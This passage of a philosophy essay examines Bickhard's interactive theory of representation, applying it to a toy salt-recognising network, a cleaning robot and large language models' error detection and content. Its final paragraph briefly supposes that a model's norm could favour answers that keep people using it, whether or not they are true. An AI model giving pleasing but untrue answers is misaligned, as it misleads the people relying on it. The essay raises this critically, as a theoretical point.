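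The pattern also survives some changes, which further supports Bickhard's argument. If the child shuts her eyes, she loses all four views, just as she does if the block burns. But her web differs between the two cases, because she can get the views back in the first case by opening her eyes. She is in effect treating the block as something that doesn't depend on her looking at it.

It is less clear that she is representing a *block*. A device that sent the right signals to her nerves at the right moments would also fulfil all her anticipations. The content then seems to be "a block, or anything else that would respond to me in the same way", which resembles the "cat or small fox" that caused trouble for the crude causal theory. The problem seems to return here in another form, although Bickhard says it arises only for theories based on correspondence. He partly accepts the result in *Levels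 of Representationality*, where he writes that patterns of possible interaction are like presentations of objects, or "their guises, not the individuals themselves".

### A perfect copy

Suppose someone replaces the child's block overnight with a copy that looks, feels and behaves exactly like it. If the child thinks only that this is something she can turn, stack and chew, she isn't wrong about anything, as Bickhard's theory correctly implies.

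He argues similarly about Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a liquid that seems just like water is chemically different. Many philosophers hold that people there think about a different substance than we do, even if everything inside their heads is the same. Bickhard replies that an interactive representation "does not specify uniquely what it is a representation of", and he considers this a strength. An animal needs to tell situations apart only as finely as its actions require. A chemist could tell the two liquids apart, but Bickhard counts a chemical test as another kind of perceptual interaction, so the chemist differs only in having more anticipations that could fail.

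The copy causes more trouble once the child is old enough to think "my old block is in the box". That thought is now false, but nothing she does with the copy will reveal the error. Bickhard often appeals to what an action presupposes; for example, drinking from a glass presupposes that it contains water and not acid. But drinking would go wrong if the glass contained acid, whereas having the copy instead of the old block doesn't make any of the child's actions fail.

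Bickhard argues that interactions only ever pick out types of situation, so it is always a further assumption, which may be false, that only one individual thing fits. This explains the child's mistake while both blocks exist, since she wrongly assumes that only one block fits her pattern. But suppose the person who swapped the blocks burned the original, and the replacement is now the only block of its kind. Then exactly one block fits the pattern, as she assumes, and she is still wrong. Her thought is about the burned block because that is the one she used to play with.

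A defender of history-based content can say this directly. Bickhard's best answer may be his view that referring to an individual is something people do in relation to the world, and can fail to do. They claim to have done it and hold one another to the claim, but nothing inside them guarantees success. Bickhard can then say that the child has failed to single out her old block, but he also has to concede that her present organisation does not settle which block she is thinking of.

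### Thoughts that no action can tell apart

Bickhard can easily distinguish some thoughts that have the same practical upshot. Any flat triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles. But someone thinking about the sides anticipates what a ruler will show, while someone thinking about the angles anticipates what a protractor will show.

A harder pair of thoughts concerns the block in the closed box. One is that the block stays there. The other is that it stops existing whenever nothing anyone does could reveal it, and returns as soon as something could. Shaking, weighing or opening the box will give the same results either way, so the two thoughts produce the same anticipations even though they can't both be true.

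Bickhard does not discuss such pairs in *Levels of Representationality*, *Interaction and Representation* or *Interactivism*. He could reply that he counts speech as interaction, and that people who held the two views would say different things. This would help us tell the people apart, but it would not explain what makes one of them right about the block. He could also deny that there are two thoughts here. That would fit poorly with his claim that objects are patterns of interaction only as far as our knowledge of them goes, and not in their own nature. If there is more to the block than the pattern, we should be able to think about the rest.

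The past raises a similar problem. Bickhard explains memory as rebuilding the course of one's own earlier experience. The rebuilding can go beyond the original experience, so the child might realise today that she left the lid open yesterday. According to *Interactivism Imagined*, his later book extends this to imaginative "memories" of episodes that lie in the future or never happened.

But none of this covers the thought that a dinosaur drank from a certain river one morning seventy million years ago. No series of actions leads back to that morning. If the thought were about the footprints and bones that someone might find now, it would lose its content once every trace had gone, even though it would still be true. It might instead be about what someone would have seen by the river at the time. That suits a theory built on conditionals, but something in the thinker must then mark the scene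 as real rather than fictional. In the same three works, Bickhard does not say what that would be.

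## A network that recognises salt: internal content in artificial systems

Salt, like the child's block, can be perceived only partly at any one time. A cook who sees white grains has to taste them to find out whether they are salty. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya designed a small neural network around this fact, hoping to meet Bickhard's demand for internal content in a system engineers could build.

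They call salt a latent structure, meaning something a system can't sense directly and has to infer. Anyone who infers that the grains are salt assumes they have certain properties all along, including ones nobody is checking. The cook can therefore plan to preserve meat with the grains before tasting them, and can also be wrong about them.

### White grains that don't taste salty

The network stores patterns, which are sets of elements that should occur either together or not at all. In the simplest version, salt has two patterns, {looking, white} and {tasting, salty}. A pattern becomes applicable when at least half of its elements are present, and it is complete when all of them are. The network infers salt if three conditions hold:

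1. At least one of salt's patterns is complete.
2. None of its patterns is applicable but incomplete.
3. Nothing unexpected is present.

| Elements present | {looking, white} | {tasting, salty} | Salt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| looking, white | complete | not applicable | yes |
| looking, white, tasting | complete | incomplete | no |
| looking, white, tasting, salty | complete | complete | yes |
| looking, white, tasting, salty, burning | complete | complete | no |

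When the cook only looks, the sight of white grains is enough for the network to infer "salt". Once the cook tastes them, the other pattern applies. If no salty taste follows, that pattern is incomplete and the network drops "salt", although the grains are still white. The last row shows a different kind of surprise. Salt shouldn't burn, grow mould or turn people blue, and nobody could learn a full list of the things it doesn't do. Any element therefore counts against "salt" unless something the network has inferred accounts for it.

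Two kinds of error unit inhibit the "salt" unit. One kind becomes active when an expected element, such as the salty taste, is missing, and the other when an element that should not be there, such as sweetness, is present. A "sugar" unit also competes with "salt" to account for the input, so a sweet taste favours "sugar". Both concept units excite themselves, which lets them stay active after the input that started them has gone.

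This small illustrative simulation has two concepts and a handful of elements, and it shows how the units respond to a few situations. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya describe no training and give the network no body. They suggest that the same circuit could repeat in layers, with "salt" as an element of "anchovies", and that the brain's cortex may contain something similar, but the simulation is not evidence for either suggestion.

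They also give a practical reason for having a "salt" unit. Suppose a system stores *N* facts about salt and should be able to recall any one of them from any other. If every fact connects directly to every fact, the system needs *N*² connections. If each fact has one connection to a central "salt" unit and one back from it, the system needs only 2*N*. For ten facts, that is 20 connections instead of 100 (or instead of 90, if no fact connects to itself).

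The saving in wiring explains why a central unit might be useful in a brain or an engineered system, but not why the unit represents anything. A telephone exchange saves wire in the same way without representing anything. The error units matter more for representation, and one could attach them to directly connected facts too, though this would take more wiring.

### The painted face and the two balls

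Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya deny that an ordinary feedforward network, in which signals pass only from input to output, represents in their sense. Their example is a classifier that sorts faces by age and has learned to respond to wrinkles and long ear lobes. If someone paints wrinkles on a young face, the classifier outputs "old". Its engineers would call this a mistake, but from the classifier's own perspective it is not one, because the visual pattern it responds to is there and nothing in the classifier goes beyond that pattern.

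The painted face raises the same question as the frog's dot. A follower of Millikan could say that training selected the classifier's responses because they matched people's ages, so "old" is false of the young face. A follower of Neander could say that the classifier correctly detected wrinkles. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's verdict depends on setting the training history aside, so it will persuade only those who already accept Bickhard's argument against appealing to history.

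Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's other example is an observer that uses Bayesian inference, which works out the most probable cause of what one senses. The observer lives in a toy world with one red ball and one green ball, looks at one of them, and infers "ball A" or "ball B". "Ball A" is little more than a label for redness, so again there is nothing hidden that the observer could be wrong about. They accept that Bayesian systems often do infer latent, or hidden, structures.

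Suppose the light in the toy world is poor, so that each ball shows its true colour on only nine looks in ten. If the balls are equally likely, one red look gives ball A a probability of 0.9. If a second, independent look at the same ball shows green, the probability falls to 0.5. The observer can now be wrong about the ball and can find evidence against its own conclusion. It uses the same method of inference as before and needed only a model in which one ball can look like the other. One could improve the face classifier in a similar way, by adding voice recordings and a unit that responds when voice and face disagree.

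### What gives "salty" its content?

The salt network's designers chose the names of its units. If someone renames "white" as "red", "tasting" as "listening", "salty" as "siren" and "salt" as "fire engine", every unit will switch on and off as before. The connections alone therefore don't make the top unit about salt. It seems to be about salt because one of the units below it is about saltiness. If so, it borrows its content from that unit, as Morse code borrows its content from the letters it stands for.

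The "salty" unit can't get its content in the same way, because it has no patterns of its own. It doesn't represent anything by the test Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya apply to wrinkles, since it has no hidden properties to be wrong about. Adding another layer below it would only postpone the problem, because the layers have to end at the sensors.

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard points out that transduction, strictly speaking, is the conversion of one form of energy into another. A taste sensor can do this without any information about what it is responding to, so "transducing" saltiness doesn't give the unit its content. When a scientist calls the result an encoding of saltiness, it is the scientist who knows what the sensor responds to. So if "salty" needs content of its own, the regress returns one level down.

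The regress does not return if "salty" needs no content. On Bickhard's theory, the unit would merely be in contact with the surroundings, and the content would belong to the link between tasting and the state that follows. That link can be false of the grains, although neither the tasting nor the following state can be. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya come close to this view when they describe their patterns as patterns of *interaction*.

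Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's circuit doesn't quite implement Bickhard's theory. An anticipation runs from an action to its outcome, whereas the elements of a pattern predict each other equally. The network also doesn't taste anything, since "tasting" is an input like "white". Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suggest that error signals could drive behaviour. If someone is curing meat, an active error unit could signal that salt is missing and prompt them to fetch some. A network that controlled a body in this way would be much closer to Bickhard's theory.

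It would also make the new labels less troubling. A network that moves a tongue and takes its inputs from taste sensors is not interchangeable with one connected to a microphone. But a white powder that tasted exactly like salt would still satisfy both patterns. The content would be something like "white, salty stuff", not "sodium chloride", just as the child's pattern also fitted a perfect copy of her block.

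### Bickhard's instructions for building a machine

Bickhard does not restrict representation to living things. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard writes that the necessary principles are "in-principle easy to design and to build", though interesting examples would be complex. The two early papers on machines give three conditions:

1. **Contact.** The machine interacts with its surroundings and ends up in one of several internal states, depending on what the surroundings are like.
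2. **Content.** That state indicates which further activity is available.
3. **Detectable error.** The activity serves a goal of the machine, so that its failure is a condition inside the machine that can affect what it does next.

An imaginary cleaning robot could meet all three. To reach its charger, it first briefly turns its wheels. If they grip, it enters state A and drives fast, and if they slip, it enters state B and crawls. In effect, state A attributes a property to the floor, namely that driving fast will work there. If the robot then skids and never registers that it has arrived, that attribution was false, and the robot's own state reflects the failure.

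Bickhard mentions another kind of failure, instrumental error, which he distinguishes from the falsity of the indication. The fast drive may go exactly as it should but leave the robot against a wall, no nearer to recharging. The bacterium that swims smoothly towards a useless sweet substance seems to make this kind of error.

An error has few consequences in a machine this simple. Bickhard admits that its representing is therefore in a sense epiphenomenal, which is the charge he brings against Millikan. He proposes adding a second system that stays inactive while things go well and tries out changes to the machine's organisation when they don't, so that the machine would learn from its failures. His admission implies that having content internal to a system is not enough to make that content affect what the system does.

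The early paper on building a machine assumes the goal. But if the designer chose it, a failed drive may be a failure only for the designer, just as the wrong hour on a moonlit sundial is an error only for people. Bickhard's account of self-maintenance is meant to supply goals that belong to the system. The robot fits that account only partly. A starved bacterium falls apart, whereas a robot without a charge stops but stays intact, and will work again if recharged a year later.

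### Does a trained network detect its own prediction errors?

Engineers apply the word "representation" to almost any internal state of a trained network. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the word's meanings into three levels in *Use and usability*. At the first level, common in machine learning, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a form the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it.

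The first level doesn't allow for misrepresentation, as Baker and colleagues show with glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Someone who has just put them on reaches left for a cup that is on the right. The visual system seems to have misrepresented where the cup is, but its states still carry as much information about the cup as before. So showing that a network's states carry information about age or saltiness doesn't show that the network could misrepresent either.

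Bickhard similarly argues that the correspondences a network acquires through training are still only correspondences, even though nobody put them there by hand and they can look like new representations. In his view, a "training" origin no more makes them representations than a causal origin does. This argument has the same gap as the one about the neutrino counter, but his question about error detection doesn't depend on it.

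Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, begin their training by predicting text. Williams (2025) describes the procedure in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Given a piece of text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A calculation then compares the prediction with the actual token, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual token, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.

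The network produces the probabilities, but the training procedure makes this comparison, calculates the error and changes the connections. The comparison stops when training ends, and developers usually fix the connections at that point. The model that people then use has no access to the error measure that shaped it, so training a network on prediction error does not enable it to detect its own errors.

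One could object that this draws the boundary of the system in the wrong place. In Lena, the trained rat, the effect of a missing pellet and the connection it weakened were in the same brain. If we count the network and its training procedure as one system, that system does detect prediction errors. It also resembles the learning machine Bickhard describes, since failure changes its organisation. This seems a fair description of a network during training, but it doesn't apply to the finished model.

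Even in training, a network's error is a wrong prediction of the text, not a false statement. A network that completes a popular myth in the usual way has predicted well. Williams notes that if the most likely continuation of a text is false, this part of the training does nothing to discourage it.

### Models that check their own work

In 2022, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya wrote that standard approaches in AI were "notoriously bad" at noticing things out of the ordinary, an ability they considered a hallmark of common sense. They hoped that error units like theirs would lead to systems capable of reasoning and abstraction. Those remarks are now dated, because language models reason through problems at length and find and correct many of their own mistakes during use.

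*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) directly compares older, conventional models with newer ones trained to reason step by step. The models must find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, for example in arithmetic or word sorting. Conventional models do poorly on all five of the test's tasks. The newer models do better than conventional models of similar or even larger size, and come close to the maximum score on some tasks.

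Finding a wrong step in a given text might be a skill like any other. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model when the mistake is its own. They had models answer a question, verify the answer and then try to correct it. At the line break just after the answer, the models had an internal signal related to confidence. This signal was a better predictor of whether a model would detect its error than the confidence it expressed in words. The signal also predicted which errors the model could correct, which the model's outward behaviour did not.

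When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer, interventions using the signal restored the model's ability to detect errors. This is evidence that the signal is a cause inside the model, of the kind Bickhard finds missing in history-based content. Nobody had to wire in error units for particular concepts, as someone did in the salt network.

A model that checks its work while in use can detect some of its own errors without its training procedure, and the result can alter what it does next. This meets Bickhard's test of system-detectable error. These errors also differ in kind from training errors, because a model that rejects its own sum is responding to a wrong answer rather than an improbable token.

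The effect of such checking depends on where the evidence comes from. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates correction that relies only on the model from correction guided by outside signals, such as search results or a program's output. In 2023, researchers found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. The 2026 paper argues that there is no general answer to whether unaided correction works, because its effect may vary by task.

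A model that checks its own answer unaided is testing for coherence, so the check has the same limits as the frog's comparison of its eyes and mouth. If training has left the model with a false belief that fits everything else it has learned, it can check the answer repeatedly and find nothing wrong.

Outside feedback brings a model closer to the cleaning robot. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, reads that a test has failed and rewrites the faulty line. The test result distinguishes one situation from another and leads the model to select a particular change. If the test fails again, the change has not achieved its purpose. The model's connections stay the same, but the record of the failure remains in the text it is working from and affects its next attempt. By the three conditions in Bickhard's early papers, this looks like representation, provided that passing the test counts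 as the system's own goal.

### Content from training and surroundings

Externalists about AI hold that a model's states can have content without the model detecting anything. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question.

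She can learn more from the network's history. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. The same initial program, trained on other data, could have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever argue that we should explain the content of AI systems by such external facts, and that existing externalist theories need revision because they are too closely tied to human beings.

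This explains well why 550 is a credit score, but the network's content seems to come from the assessors. They could already think about creditworthiness, and the network's outputs are about it because theirs were. This doesn't start a regress, since the assessors don't have to keep interpreting the network. But it does make SmartCredit a poor model of how representation could begin where there was none, which Bickhard's theory is meant to explain.

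Williams uses history more sparingly, to decide what counts as success for a language model. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained only to predict text still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because that is what people are likely to write. Many models are also trained on human ratings of their answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On Williams's account, such a model can have the task of answering truly, in which case "Warsaw" is a failure.

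Williams combines this with the idea that content comes from shared structure. In one experiment he discusses, Merullo and colleagues found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to its internal state. Adding the same list to its state for "China" tended to favour "Beijing", though the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The relation between these states thus helps produce the answer, as the groove in the card helps steer the toy car.

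But the structure might match the statistics of words rather than the facts about countries. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Williams proposes altering a model's internal structure to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. This experiment would be informative, but its result could depend on whether "performance" means producing true sentences or probable ones. According to Williams, the training history determines which it means.

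Bickhard's two lions therefore have a counterpart in artificial systems. Two models could have exactly the same connections even though one was trained only on prediction and the other also on human ratings. If Poland moved its capital, both would still answer "Warsaw" when asked for it, but on Williams's account only one of them would fail. Nothing in either model would reflect that difference. Ordinary copies of a model don't differ in this way, because a copied file shares the history of the original, much as a cub shares its parents' lineage.

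Another externalist proposal is that a model trained on people's writing might use "salt" to mean salt because people have long used the word that way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that, according to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do. If so, even an externalist must require a present fact about the speaker as well as a history of use. The two sides dispute whether a language model has such intentions.

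The recent "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" about large models seems to avoid history altogether. According to this hypothesis, models trained on different data arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similar arrangements don't determine what the states are about. Two face classifiers that both respond to painted wrinkles could match perfectly, and we still wouldn't know whether either represents age.

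Landau and Keren also report that Gröger and colleagues found that much of the similarity was accidental. Larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches, and many of the reported effects disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. Landau and Keren turn instead to Shea's view that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he learns from feedback. A language model could likewise acquire content through training, even though it never evolved. But Bickhard's objection to basing content on learning history applies to this view as much as to Dretske's theory.

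### Is anything at stake for a machine?

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, draw on Bickhard to argue that computation alone can't produce a mind. Their main subject is consciousness, but part of their argument concerns norms. They hold that a physical process counts as a computation only under a description someone has chosen, such as one that treats one voltage as a 1 and another as a 0. In their view, such a description can't make anything matter to the machine, whereas hunger matters to an animal because the animal's existence depends on eating.

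The point about descriptions is the weaker part of this argument. In a reply that Bishop and Nasuto quote, Ryota Kanai writes, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." The electrical state that records a failed test changes what the machine does next, however anyone describes it. Bishop and Nasuto answer that a machine could have the right causal organisation and still have nothing at stake, which is much closer to Bickhard's concern.

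Bishop and Nasuto also require more of a system than Bickhard does. Following the biologist Robert Rosen, they hold that the activity of the whole system must produce and maintain every part, and that a system either has this property completely or lacks it. Bickhard's account of norms begins with a candle flame, which doesn't produce its own wax or wick. He also thinks that mind emerged by degrees and that any line between the mental and the non-mental is arbitrary. Bishop and Nasuto still allow that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical organisation.

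*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* treats language models as a new kind of evidence. Every earlier system that performed well cognitively had begun to represent before anyone could study it, whereas language models may have come to perform well without clearly having begun to represent. The paper requires that a representation be directed at something, that the system use it in a way that depends on what it is about, and that failure count as failure within the system's own organisation. The work of Kumaran and colleagues is relevant to the requirement about failure, and Williams's proposed experiment could test whether a model's processing depends on countries or only on words.

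Neither would show that the failure is bad for the model. Nor would the broad definition of function in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, where Bickhard counts an effect of an organised process as functional if it makes the process more likely to continue or to occur again. Useful answers do this for a language model, because people pay to keep running models that give them. Giving such answers therefore serves a function for the model, even though it depends on people for its electricity. The norm would then favour whatever keeps people using the model, and an answer can do that without being true.
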